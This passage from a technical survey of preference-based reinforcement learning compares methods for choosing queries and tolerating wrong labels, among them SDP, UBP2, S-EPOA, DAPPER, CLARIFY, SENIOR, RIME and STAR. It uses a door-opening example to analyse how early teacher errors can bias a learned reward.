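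The researchers in this study told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both attempts were poor, but to treat rapid spinning as worse than barely moving. The researchers had already identified a good measure of progress and its main exception. The study is therefore good evidence that SDP works with human labels when people have such a rule, but weaker evidence for tasks like door opening, where nobody may have noticed that hovering does not lead to success.

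### When poor data contain something useful

SDP depends on random behaviour earning almost no reward. Muslimani and Taylor found that the true rewards of random behaviour were close to zero on simulated locomotion tasks, but they did not check Meta-World, where the assumption is less secure. On the door task, a step that SDP labels zero could be worth 2 points if the gripper is at the handle.

A bigger concern is that random actions occasionally make progress. If the arm happens to pull the door open during the random phase, SDP trains the reward model to assign an open door no more reward than random movement. Because the queries exclude those clips, the teacher never compares them with a failure. On the manipulation tasks, Muslimani and Taylor also counted 9,000 steps of novelty-seeking exploration as poor data, and the agent is more likely to have moved something during those steps than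 during random ones.

Relabelling can undo part of the damage if the agent later opens the door again and the teacher prefers those clips. Performance on a walking task dropped when Muslimani and Taylor kept the zero labels in the replay buffer fixed. SDP failed when they replaced the random data with steps from a fully trained running agent.

Part of SDP's benefit comes from what the poor data contain. When Muslimani and Taylor trained the reward model to predict zero for 50,000 random lists of numbers instead of real steps, the walking agent's final performance was significantly lower. The reward model seems to need examples of actual failures, not just a starting prediction of zero.

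### Naming behaviours instead of ranking them

Hussonnois and colleagues change what the teacher is asked as well as the behaviour the teacher sees. Their agent first learns varied skills. The teacher then sees one segment at a time and either names the useful behaviour in it, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these names, and the agent earns a reward for behaviour that the network classifies as useful.

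They calculate how often a query tells the agent something about useful behaviour. Let $p$ be the probability that a random segment is irrelevant, and suppose the other segments fall evenly into $K$ useful categories. A naming query is informative with probability $1-p$. For a comparison, they assume that the teacher judges one chosen category at a time. The first segment must then belong to that category and the second must not:

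$$P_{\text{compare}} = q(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{1-p}{K}$$

If half of all segments are irrelevant, a naming query is informative 50% of the time. A comparison is informative 19% of the time with two categories and 3% with sixteen. Counting pairs in either order doubles these figures to 38% and 6%, but comparisons still become less useful as the number of categories grows.

Door opening has only one useful category, so this advantage disappears. If 1% of segments show an open door, 1% of naming queries include a success, while 2% of random pairs compare a success with a failure. Hussonnois and colleagues consider naming unnecessary when only one behaviour is useful.

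Naming could still help with early failures, because the teacher can mark hovering and the clumsy pull as irrelevant without ranking them. This avoids a misaligned label but gives the agent no guidance about which failure is closer to success. If the teacher makes "holding the handle" a separate useful category, the agent gets guidance again but may settle for holding the handle.

To find more useful segments, Hussonnois and colleagues discard those that the network predicts to be irrelevant and divide the rest evenly among the categories. This raised the share of useful labels above 50% on all four robots. Early on, however, the network could misclassify the first clip of an open door as irrelevant, and the filter would then discard it before the teacher saw it.

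In a test on a simple navigation task, members of the research team who were familiar with the task gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes.

People's answers differed from the scripted labels 30% of the time, partly because they often accepted a path that ended just outside the target area. The agent still learned skills similar to those it learned from scripted labels.

### Planning towards uncertain outcomes

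*UBP2* needs no demonstrations, earlier data or pre-trained models. Its agent learns three sets of networks, which predict the next state, the reward and the long-term value. Before each action, it imagines many possible action sequences over the next $H$ steps and looks for the one with the highest score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

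Here $\mu^r$ and $\mu^q$ are the average predictions of reward and value. The terms $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ measure uncertainty about the reward, the next state and the value, and the weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again, repeating this until the query budget runs out, after about 417,000 steps on Door Open.

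The main results are success rates averaged over a million steps of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise the score. On Door Open, UBP2 scored 71%, compared with 62% for the same planner without UBP2's uncertainty terms and query rule, and 42% for RUNE. The difference between the two planners was not statistically significant on this task. Over ten tasks, UBP2 averaged 76% and the simpler planner 63%.

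Tests of the separate terms suggest that uncertainty about the next state matters most for opening doors. The five versions that sought it scored between 69% and 85% on Door Open, compared with 59% to 68% for the four that did not. The version without reward uncertainty scored 85%, higher than the full method. This may be because predictions of the next state do not depend on the teacher's labels, so misaligned labels cannot reduce the uncertainty about an untried pull on the door. Most of these versions had only five runs, and reward uncertainty made little difference on average across the ten tasks.

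The query rule also had a large effect. When entropy sampling replaced it, the score on Door Open fell to 0.1%. Better exploration may therefore help little if the sampler keeps choosing the wrong pairs. All the labels came from a scripted teacher, so the experiments do not show how well the planner works when a person mislabels pairs.

### What each method needs

The methods have different requirements and can reduce different label faults. The last two columns are partly inferred, since none of these experiments counted misaligned labels in the first rounds.

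| Method | Requirement | Fault it can reduce | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty pre-training (Lee and colleagues) | Extra exploration | Comparisons of nearly identical clips | Varied clips may all be failures |
| Demonstrations (Ibarz and colleagues) | Someone who can do the task | Misaligned labels caused by a lack of successes | Poor demonstrations and later human errors |
| SDP (Muslimani and Taylor) | Poor data and a known minimum reward | Uninformative comparisons of obvious failures | Rare progress in the poor data |
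| Naming behaviours (Hussonnois and colleagues) | A set of useful categories | Forced choices between irrelevant clips | Little guidance before useful behaviour appears |
| UBP2 | Computing power for planning | Uninformative comparisons after the first rounds | The first labels still compare failures |

More variety can also expose a fault in the scripted teacher. Once exploration produces a clumsy pull on the door, the teacher can wrongly prefer hovering to pulling. Variety helps with misaligned labels only if it includes behaviour good enough for the teacher to rank correctly, such as opening the door wide.

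## Choosing pairs that a person can tell apart

Even when exploration has produced varied behaviour, the sampler may pair two clips that a person cannot rank, and disagreement sampling tends to favour pairs with close returns. Four methods try to select pairs that are easier to judge. S-EPOA and DAPPER compare clips from different policies, while CLARIFY and SENIOR filter clips that are already stored.

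### How people judge similar clips

For S-EPOA, Mu and colleagues themselves watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair. They labelled 60 queries for each of several gaps in return, and they agreed with the return less often as the gap narrowed. Their instructions followed the reward. For the two-legged Walker, they had to prefer the robot that stood upright and then the faster one. The test therefore shows how well people can see a difference in return, but not whether the return is the right standard.

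Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, ran a test with five participants, who all answered the same 105 queries about a walking four-legged robot. The clips came from policies that combined five body heights with five angles of tilt. Participants saw a reference clip of the target posture above the two candidates and could answer "left", "right" or "can't decide". To measure the difficulty of a query, the researchers scaled each of the $K$ features to run from 0 to 1 and calculated each clip's distance from the target:

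$$d(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|f_k(\tau)-f_k^*\right|$$

Here $f_k(\tau)$ is the clip's average value for feature $k$, and $f_k^*$ is the target value. A query is hard if the two clips' distances to the target are nearly equal. On about 60% of the hardest queries, participants could not decide between the clips. They always decided when the distances differed by more than 0.4. When they chose, they picked the closer clip more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty, and always when the difference was above 0.3.

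By this measure, two clips can be impossible to rank and still look very different. The target height is 45 cm, so a robot at 37 cm and one at 53 cm are both 8 cm away from it, although the second stands 16 cm higher.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, labelled pairs of clips of a walking robot, a robot arm hammering a nail and an arm turning a dial. They used 20 queries for each size of gap between the two clips' returns, across three random seeds, and could skip unclear pairs. As the gap grew, they skipped fewer pairs, and their labels more often favoured the clip with the higher return.

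The researchers again did the labelling, and their instructions for the dial task show why labels that agree with return may not agree with success. They were to prefer the clip in which the arm reached the dial more accurately. If the clips were equal on that, they compared how well the gripper had closed, and if those were also equal, which arm was nearer the target position. Someone who follows these rules will prefer an arm resting precisely on the dial to one that turns it with a clumsy grip.

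Errors on similar clips may also do less harm than other errors, because similar clips usually have similar rewards. Li and colleagues tested this with RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels, by making 40% of the labels wrong. When the errors fell mainly on clips with similar states and actions, Walker's return was higher than with random errors (360 compared with 120), but returns were lower for HalfCheetah (270 compared with 309) and Quadruped (89 compared with 102). Errors on pairs with nearly equal *predicted* returns were much worse for HalfCheetah, whose return fell to 2.

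Vision-language models also mislabel pairs of similar images. When Li and colleagues used a small one to label preferences for a pole-balancing task, 46% of its labels were wrong, mostly on such pairs. The agent trained on these labels still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. In a harder task, moving a ball into a goal with a robot arm, neither kind of label produced a successful policy. Avoiding pairs that look alike will waste fewer questions, but it may not prevent the most damaging errors.

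### Comparing clips from different policies

The four methods' main experiments used quite different teachers and budgets:

| Method | Tasks | Scripted teacher | Queries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-EPOA | Four running and walking tasks; opening a door or window and pressing a button | Guesses if the returns of the two whole episodes differ by less than 10–30% of the recent average | 1,000 or 2,000 for running and walking; 30,000 for the others |
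| DAPPER | Posture and gait of a four-legged robot | Declines to choose if the distances to the target are too close | Up to 2,000 |
| CLARIFY | Seven Meta-World tasks, one running task and one walking task | Skips if the segments' returns differ by less than 50% or 70% of the average for that length | 1,000 for Meta-World; 500 for running; 200 for walking |
| SENIOR | Six Meta-World tasks | Always picks the higher return | 250 or 1,000 |

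S-EPOA teaches the agent a range of skills before the first query. A skill is a list of ten numbers, $z$, that the policy receives as an extra input, so one network can behave in many ways. The agent earns a reward for reaching states that are typical of its current skill but rare overall:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

Here $q(s \mid z)$ is the estimated probability of state $s$ under skill $z$, and $p(s)$ is its probability across all skills. This phase took 500,000 steps on some tasks and a million on Door Open and the two Quadruped tasks. In the same comparison, PEBBLE explored for 9,000 steps.

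A second network, $R(z)$, then learns to predict how much learned reward each skill earns. For a pair of clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, the score is

$$I = \left(1 + |R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + D\right)$$

where $D$ is the ensemble's disagreement. S-EPOA scales the skill difference and $D$ to run from 0 to 1, draws random pairs and sends those with the highest scores to the teacher. Suppose two similar skills differ by 0.1 and have a disagreement of 1, while two different skills differ by 0.9 and have a disagreement of 0.3. The scores are 2.2 and 2.5, so S-EPOA chooses the different skills, whereas disagreement sampling would choose the similar ones.

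Mu and colleagues report that S-EPOA outperformed PEBBLE, RUNE, RIME and SURF in most environments. SURF extends PEBBLE by adding the reward model's own confident predictions as labels. In one comparison with 500 queries, S-EPOA scored 444 ± 39 and SURF scored 404 ± 116. With 2,000 queries, S-EPOA scored 507 ± 19 and SURF scored 488 ± 22.

Much of the gain may come from the long pre-training. On Quadruped running, the skills improved performance even with ordinary disagreement sampling, and the new sampler improved it further. But that sampler raised the share of pairs the teacher could tell apart by only 3 percentage points on this task, compared with 16 on Cheetah running and 22 on Walker running. S-EPOA also learned faster than the other methods when the teacher made no errors, so easier pairs cannot fully explain the gain.

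DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model, because a policy that continues from its predecessor tends to keep the same habits. Each query compares the newest policy with an earlier one. The teacher's answers train two models. A preference reward $R^H$ learns from the answers in which the teacher chose a clip, and a discriminator $D$ learns to predict whether the teacher can choose at all. The next policy then maximises

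$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

where $R^D$ is the average predicted probability that the teacher could rank the new behaviour against the earlier policies. DAPPER therefore rewards the agent for behaving in ways that are easy to compare.

The discriminator is also meant to guide the choice of the earlier policy, which is picked with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha D}$. With the published setting of $\alpha = 0.001$, however, these weights lie between 1 and 1.001. As the formula stands, the choice is almost uniformly random, so the benefit must come from how DAPPER trains the new policies.

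In Kadokawa and colleagues' experiments, DAPPER reached the target posture with fewer queries than the other methods. When the teacher needed a gap of 0.4 to decide, a version without $R^D$ took more than three times as many queries as DAPPER, and the methods that draw both clips from a single policy, including PEBBLE, did not reach the posture within 2,000 queries. DAPPER also beat a single-policy baseline when the teacher could rank every pair, so varied policies help even when no query is too hard to answer.

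DAPPER also did better with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the teacher. GPT-5 did not pick a preferred option in 24% of DAPPER's queries, compared with 47% of the single-policy baseline's. When it did pick one, it was right 85% of the time for DAPPER and 62% for the baseline.

These results provide little evidence about agents that cannot yet do the task. DAPPER trains each policy for about 4.9 million simulated steps before the teacher answers ten questions. Separate constraints make the robot walk forward at about 1 metre per second without turning or colliding with anything. The teacher therefore mostly judges the style of a robot that can already walk.

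The distance formula may explain why DAPPER failed when Kadokawa and colleagues raised the teacher's threshold well above the human range. For posture, a clip can be at most about 0.71 from the target. If the teacher needs the two clips' distances to differ by 0.4, at least one clip must be within 0.31 of the target. If no policy gets that close, the teacher cannot decide on any pair, and the preference reward has nothing to learn from.

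### Filtering stored clips

CLARIFY selects queries from a fixed dataset. It uses an encoder, a network that turns each segment into a point $z$ described by 16 numbers. The aim is for pairs that the teacher can judge to lie far apart and for unclear pairs to lie close together. The ambiguity loss expresses this directly:

$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}\lVert z_0-z_1\rVert + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unclear}}\lVert z_0-z_1\rVert$$

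With few labels, this loss can overfit or move different unclear segments to the same point. CLARIFY therefore adds a quadrilateral loss, which takes two clear queries at a time. If $z_+$ and $z'_+$ are the winners and $z_-$ and $z'_-$ the losers, it is

$$L_{\text{quad}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_+-z'_-\rVert + \lVert z'_+-z_-\rVert - \lVert z_+-z'_+\rVert - \lVert z_--z'_-\rVert\right]$$

Minimising it moves winners towards winners and losers towards losers, and pushes the two groups apart.

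To choose new queries, CLARIFY sorts past queries by distance and calculates $c$, the share of queries at each distance that the teacher could judge. It computes two weights, $\max(0, 2c-1)$ and $c/(1-c)$, scales each to sum to 1 over all distances, and averages them. Pairs at distances with a higher weight are more likely to pass the filter. From the pairs that pass, CLARIFY picks those with the most disagreement.

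Suppose half the candidate pairs are close together and half are far apart, and the teacher can judge 40% of the close pairs and 80% of the distant ones. The averaged weights are 0.07 for close pairs and 0.93 for distant ones, so the filter raises the expected share of pairs the teacher can judge from 60% to 77%, before the final choice by disagreement.

Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with OPRL, which uses disagreement sampling, and with a plain reward model that presumably received random pairs. Each table cell gives the share of clear queries, then the success rate, or the return for walking. The teacher skipped pairs that differed by less than 50% of the average.

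| Task | Plain reward model | OPRL | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 47%; 14% | 32%; 57% | 76%; 78% |
| Hammer | 50%; 0.1% | 13%; 15% | 63%; 27% |
| Sweep Into | 37%; 23% | 26%; 61% | 69%; 68% |
| Walker, walking | 36%; 323 | 16%; 646 | 47%; 796 |

Disagreement sampling produced fewer clear queries than the plain method on all four tasks, which supports the argument that it favours pairs that are hard to judge. Yet it led to better policies, so a clear query is not necessarily a useful one. On Hammer, about 130 labels from disagreement sampling gave a 15% success rate, while about 500 from the plain method gave almost no successes.

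This comparison may be unreliable because another table in the paper lists the plain model at 57% on Dial Turn and 61% on Sweep Into with the same number of queries. Those figures match OPRL's in the table above, so one of the tables may be mislabeled.

Another test suggests that choosing clear pairs is not enough. When Mu and colleagues chose only the pairs most likely to be clear, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% on Dial Turn and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into. They think these pairs were too similar from one query to the next.

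CLARIFY also did better with human labels on the walking task. With 100 labels per run and three runs per method, it earned 421, compared with 266 for OPRL. The researchers again did the labelling. They could judge 63% of CLARIFY's pairs, and their choices matched the return on 87% of those. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%.

The benefit may depend on good behaviour in the dataset. On three of their Meta-World tasks, Mu and colleagues used better data than an earlier study had, so that the methods would not all fail with the skipping teacher. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports a test on poorer data, collected by agents that sought novelty and received no task reward. With 2,000 queries, CLARIFY did worse than OPRL on 13 of 16 movement and navigation tasks, and its average return was 2% to 6% lower in each of the four groups of tasks. The differences are small,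 but CLARIFY's advantage disappeared on data that resemble early experience more closely than its own datasets do.

SENIOR judges clips by the gripper's movement. For each segment, it estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster, using a function $\hat f$ that is high where many positions lie close together. The motion score of a pair is

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_t \hat f_A(p^A_t) + \sum_t \hat f_B(p^B_t)}$$

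where $p_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$. SENIOR keeps the 30% of random pairs with the highest scores. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and prefers pairs in which the two directions, $v_A$ and $v_B$, have a low cosine similarity, $v_A \cdot v_B$.

The motion score strongly penalises stillness. If the gripper stays in one place for all 50 steps of a clip, the sum of the clip's densities can be 50 times that of a clip in which the positions are far apart. If the sum for a moving clip is 1, the total is 2 for two moving clips, 51 for one moving and one still clip, and 100 for two still clips. A single still clip can therefore make the score about 25 times lower.

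SENIOR finds the direction of a movement by principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which the gripper's positions vary most but not which way the gripper moved along it. The calculation can therefore return either $v$ or $-v$ for the same movement. Unless the code fixes the sign, the direction test can wrongly give two nearly identical movements a cosine similarity near −1, the value for opposite directions.

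SENIOR bases its exploration bonus on the ratio

$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_{\text{pref}}(p)}{\hat f_{\text{exp}}(p)}$$

The numerator is the density of position $p$ in the preference data, and the denominator is its density in a sample of the agent's experience. SENIOR scales $g$ to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and shrinks over time, and adds the result to the learned reward.

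*SENIOR* reports that, with a million training steps, adding its method to PEBBLE raised average success on the six tasks from 53% to 86%, and success on Door Open from 60% to 80%. Adding it to MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting value function fits the preference data, raised the average from 54% to 97% and Door Open from 38% to 100%. Each result averages five runs.

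The scripted teacher in these runs never made a mistake, so easier pairs could not have reduced its errors. The gains must have come from more informative labels or better exploration. Nobody tested whether people found the selected pairs easier to judge. In a test where 10% of the answers were wrong, performance fell sharply on both tasks.

### Clear comparisons of two failures

A person can easily tell two clips apart and still have no reason to prefer either if both are useless for the task. For example, the arm might sweep left through empty air in one clip and right in the other. SENIOR gives this pair a high motion score and may treat the directions as opposite, and S-EPOA can learn the two sweeps as separate skills.

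Even a filter that removed exactly the pairs people cannot judge would leave mostly pairs of failures. Suppose 1% of segments show an open door, so 2% of random pairs compare a success with a failure. If people cannot judge 60% of all pairs, and none of those are success–failure pairs, filtering raises the success–failure share to 5%. A round of 64 queries would then contain about three such pairs instead of one. The other 61 would still show two failures, though some might help the agent learn to reach the handle.

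Clear pairs can also make a bias stronger. In the invented door example, hovering beat the clumsy pull by 5 points, so a teacher who sees that gap gives the misaligned label more often than one who has to guess.

CLARIFY's teacher might skip that pair or label it, depending on the average reward in the rest of the data. With a threshold of 50% and 10-step segments, an average reward of 1.8 per step makes the teacher skip any pair whose total rewards differ by less than 9 points, including this one. If the average is only 0.5, the threshold falls to 2.5 points and the teacher labels hovering as preferred. The misaligned label is therefore more likely when the data has a low average reward.

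SENIOR would probably avoid the pair, because the hovering arm barely moves. But it would also avoid a clip in which the arm rests beside a door it has just opened, so the rule removes some of the clearest examples of success along with one source of misaligned labels.

A "can't decide" option helps more directly if the teacher uses it for two useless clips, because DAPPER and CLARIFY would then learn to avoid such pairs. Early in training, though, nearly every pair may be useless. If the teacher can judge fewer than half the pairs at every distance, CLARIFY's weight $\max(0, 2c-1)$ is zero everywhere and cannot be scaled to sum to 1, so the filter cannot find clear comparisons until the teacher has made some.

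### When early labels distort the selection

S-EPOA depends most directly on the learned reward, because $R(z)$ estimates how much of that reward each skill earns. Suppose early labels lead all the reward networks to wrongly rate hovering far above pulling. Disagreement sampling would pass over this pair because the networks agree. With a scaled skill difference of 0.8 and no disagreement, S-EPOA gives the pair a score of 1.8, the same as a pair with no skill difference and a disagreement of 0.8. S-EPOA may therefore ask the teacher about this pair again, which helps if the teacher now gives a better answer.

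A false tie is harder to correct. If the networks all assign the same value to hovering and opening the door, both parts of the score are at their minimum and the pair gets 1, the lowest possible score. S-EPOA also uses the learned reward to choose what the agent does next. After each episode, it samples 50 skills and switches to the one with the highest $R(z)$, so the agent can end up hovering if that skill is overrated.

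DAPPER's discriminator learns only whether the teacher could choose, so reversing a preference does not change its training data. This limits the effect of misaligned labels, since $R^D$ has more weight than the preference reward. But Kadokawa and colleagues warn that the discriminator may be noisy or biased early in training, when it has few labels, and could lead the policy towards poor behaviour. They did not find this a serious problem in their experiments, which used at most six features.

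CLARIFY's encoder would learn the same distances if every label were reversed. The winners and losers would swap places in the quadrilateral loss, which would leave its value unchanged, and the ambiguity loss does not depend on the winner.

Reversing only some labels changes which behaviors the loss groups together. If the teacher correctly prefers hovering to flailing but wrongly prefers hovering to pulling, the loss groups pulling with flailing. The encoder may then place pulling and flailing so close together that the filter rarely selects them as a pair, even though pulling is much nearer to success.

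SENIOR selects queries using only the gripper's positions, so wrong labels cannot distort the selection scores, though they can still change which clips the agent produces. Wrong labels may affect the exploration bonus more, depending on which clips are included in the preference density. If only the preferred clips are included, a bias towards hovering also draws exploration towards the handle. If the rejected clips are included too, the bonus depends on which clips were selected for comparison, regardless of how they were labelled. In either case, the bonus adds at most 0.1 to the reward for a step, while the learned reward can range from −1 to 1, so the bonus can do little to offset a large error.

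## Training a reward model on labels that may be wrong

Some labels will be wrong however well the sampler chooses its queries, so several methods change how the reward model learns from labels. RIME drops or reverses suspicious labels, and STAR limits how far a label can widen the gap between two clips' predicted rewards. SARA learns what the preferred clips have in common, and Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting rejects candidate rewards that contradict too many labels in a batch.

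### How RIME filters labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, compare each label with the reward model's prediction for the same pair. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the teacher has picked a winner, it equals

$$D = -\ln P$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of the teacher's choice. The divergence is 0.11 if $P$ is 0.9 and 2.3 if $P$ is 0.1, the same as the cross-entropy loss for that label. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a large divergence is more likely to be wrong.

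To decide how large is too large, suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so the reverse of a correct label has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. Its divergence is at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For example, if $\rho = 0.1$, every correct label has a probability of at least 0.905, and every reversed label has a divergence of at least 2.35. RIME has no way to know which labels are correct, so it sets $\rho$ to the largest divergence among the labels it used in the previous update. It then keeps a label if its divergence is below

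$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. The weight $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is less strict early on, when the model's predictions are least reliable. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 2.85. RIME would at first drop only labels to which the model assigns a probability below 2%, and later those below 6%.

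If the divergence exceeds $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9, RIME reverses the label before training on it. This happens when the model gives the teacher's choice a probability below 0.001. RIME leaves labels between the two thresholds out of the update, but keeps them in the dataset and checks them again at the next update. Before the first update, $\rho$ is infinite, which makes the lower threshold infinite too, so RIME starts by accepting every label.

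The last part of RIME is a warm start. Cheng and colleagues noticed that PEBBLE's performance dropped when the agent switched from exploring to following the learned reward, especially with wrong labels. RIME therefore trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during exploration, and keeps it, along with the value function and policy, when the queries begin. This gives the filter a better basis for judging labels than random weights, although novelty is a poor guide to tasks like door opening.

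### RIME's results by error rate

Cheng and colleagues varied the error rate of the Mistake teacher. The table compares RIME with PEBBLE at fixed label budgets, with results averaged over five runs. The first two rows give returns and the other two give success rates.

| Task | Labels | 10% wrong: RIME, PEBBLE | 20% wrong: RIME, PEBBLE | 30% wrong: RIME, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 909, 749 | 806, 490 | 493, 230 |
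| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484, 292 | 400, 171 | 117, 125 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 99.9%, 93% | 92%, 22% | 39%, 18% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 47%, 37% | 41%, 20% | 2%, 16% |

RIME helped most when 20% of the labels were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it had no advantage on Quadruped and did worse than PEBBLE on Hammer. More labels restored much of its advantage. With twice as many labels and 30% of them wrong, RIME reached 80% on Button Press, while PEBBLE reached 22%. The main experiments in *RIME* use these larger budgets at high error rates, including 80,000 labels for Hammer with 30% errors.

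Extra labels helped less when more than 30% of them were wrong. On Walker with 1,000 labels, RIME's return was 647 with 35% errors, 498 with 40% and 164 with 45%. Using 10,000 labels raised the return at 40% only to 555. By the earlier formula, those 10,000 labels carry as much information as 400 clean ones. RIME reached 741 using 1,000 labels with 30% errors, which carry only as much information as 160 clean ones. Lack of information therefore can't explain the failure at 40%. A filter that relies on a poor reward model probably also selects its labels poorly.

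Tests of the separate parts support this. On Walker with 30% errors, the two thresholds alone raised the return only from 431 to 457, but adding a warm start raised it to 741. On Button Press, where labels were more plentiful, the thresholds alone raised success from 22% to 65%, and adding the warm start raised it to 80%. A fixed lower threshold did much worse than the moving one, with the best of five fixed values giving a return of 468 on Walker. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to selection errors that build up over training.

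Five students with no background in robotics used 100 labels to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, without knowing which algorithm had produced each pair. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert-written reward, but RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. RIME had failed on the running task with random errors at that rate, even with 10,000 labels. The students' errors may have done less harm because many were on closely matched pairs, or because some of their answers judged backflips better than the reward did.

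### How a filter can protect an early bias

RIME removes many of the labels that contradict the model, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it's wrong.

Suppose early labels have led the reward model to give hovering a 0.95 probability of being preferred to a clumsy pull on the door. The agent now hovers in most attempts, and the teacher correctly prefers the pull. In ordinary training, this label would have a gradient factor of 0.95 and would begin to correct the mistake. But its divergence is 3.0, so RIME drops it if the threshold has fallen to 2.85. If the model comes to prefer hovering strongly enough, RIME reverses the correct label and trains on it as a preference for hovering. In the 50-step segments that Cheng and colleagues used, this happens when the predicted reward for hovering is higher by an average of just 0.14 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

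The filter becomes strict by the end of training. With 30% errors, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. These values correspond to predicted probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49, so on Button Press RIME eventually kept few labels except those that already matched the model's predictions. A dropped label can return if other labels change the model's prediction, but by then those other labels must pass the same filter.

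RIME's early tolerance applies to good and bad labels alike, so it doesn't prevent this problem. RIME accepts every label in the first round, and if those labels consistently favour hovering, the filter starts with the same bias.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing this risk, in experiments where label errors depended on the clips. At error rates from 10% to 40%, methods without a filter did better than RIME in most settings. Errors on close comparisons may be hard to catch because, when the model predicts 0.5, the right and wrong labels both have a divergence of 0.69, and RIME keeps either one. On Walker, however, errors on pairs with very different joint torques did less harm than random errors. All these tests treated the return as correct, and none restricted the errors to the first rounds.

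RIME also did better than PEBBLE with the Myopic teacher, whose labels give more weight to the end of a clip. RIME's return on Walker was 952, compared with 763 for PEBBLE, and its success rate on Hammer was 71%, compared with 48%. RIME also did better on both tasks with the error-free Oracle, so at least some of this advantage probably comes from the warm start.

### STAR and the limits of softened labels

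A network can also memorise correct labels. If it has only 100 of them, it can keep widening the gap between the clips in each pair, and the resulting rewards may be erratic elsewhere. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), replace the label (1, 0) with $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$. The loss is then lowest when the predicted margin between the winner and the loser is

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

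They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, which gives a margin of 2.94, or about 0.06 per step in a 50-step segment. Training widens gaps smaller than this margin and narrows larger ones.

The second part of STAR restrains the policy, which would otherwise shift towards actions with overestimated values. STAR trains a second value function that uses only actions in the replay buffer to estimate future value. It combines the values of those actions with a soft maximum, which lies between their average and the highest value. STAR then penalises the policy for moving away from actions that have high values under this cautious estimate. On a running task, STAR's value estimates were 7% too high, compared with 32% for SURF and 25% for MRN, two earlier methods.

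Early in training, this caution could also make it harder for the agent to discover new actions. If the agent has never pulled the door, the replay buffer contains no example of pulling, and the penalty favours actions the agent already knows.

Bai and colleagues tested STAR on three locomotion and three manipulation tasks, with budgets from 100 to 4,000 labels. They divided each score by that of an agent trained on the true reward. STAR averaged 0.941, compared with 0.698 for MRN, the best of the other methods, and 0.531 for PEBBLE. On the manipulation tasks its average was 1.000, which means it matched the agent with the true reward, not that it always succeeded. When they tested the two parts separately, both mattered:

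| Task | Full STAR | Without softened labels | Without the policy restraint | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (return) | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
| Window Open | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweep Into | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

These gains seem to conflict with B-Pref. STAR's softened labels are label smoothing, and in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues had used the same targets against wrong labels without much success. When Cheng and colleagues tried them with 30% of labels wrong, success on Button Press rose from 22% to 28%, but success on Hammer fell from 9% to 4%, and the returns on Walker and Quadruped hardly changed. The obvious difference is that the scripted teacher in the STAR experiments made no errors.

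Label smoothing barely reduces the effect of a wrong label. If the model gives the better clip a probability of 0.9 and the label is wrong, smoothing lowers the gradient factor only from 0.9 to 0.85. With 30% random errors, the labels for similar pairs already average 0.7, and smoothing reduces the ideal margin from 0.85 to 0.75. Smoothing may help more when a network memorises a single wrong label, because it stops the false margin from growing past 2.94.

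Random errors in a very large dataset may do little more than reduce the amount of information, which would make wrong labels nearly the same problem as scarce ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling curve kept the same form, the square root of a logarithm, but fitted the results slightly less well. The theory behind the curve predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before this form appears.

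On Button Press, however, PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with 10,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, but only 26% of the time with 20,000 labels, 20% of them wrong. By the information formula, the first set is equivalent to 6,400 clean labels and the second to 7,200, so the agent did far worse with slightly more information. Wrong labels must therefore do some harm that a shortage of clean labels does not, probably through memorised errors and the training loop.

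Bai and colleagues also used STAR to train on fixed datasets with human labels, some of which are presumably wrong. STAR averaged about 3 points more than the best competing preference method on maze navigation and on locomotion, and about 2 points less on robot manipulation. The experiments don't measure how many labels were wrong, so they can't show whether STAR tolerates errors.

### SARA and the common pattern in preferred clips

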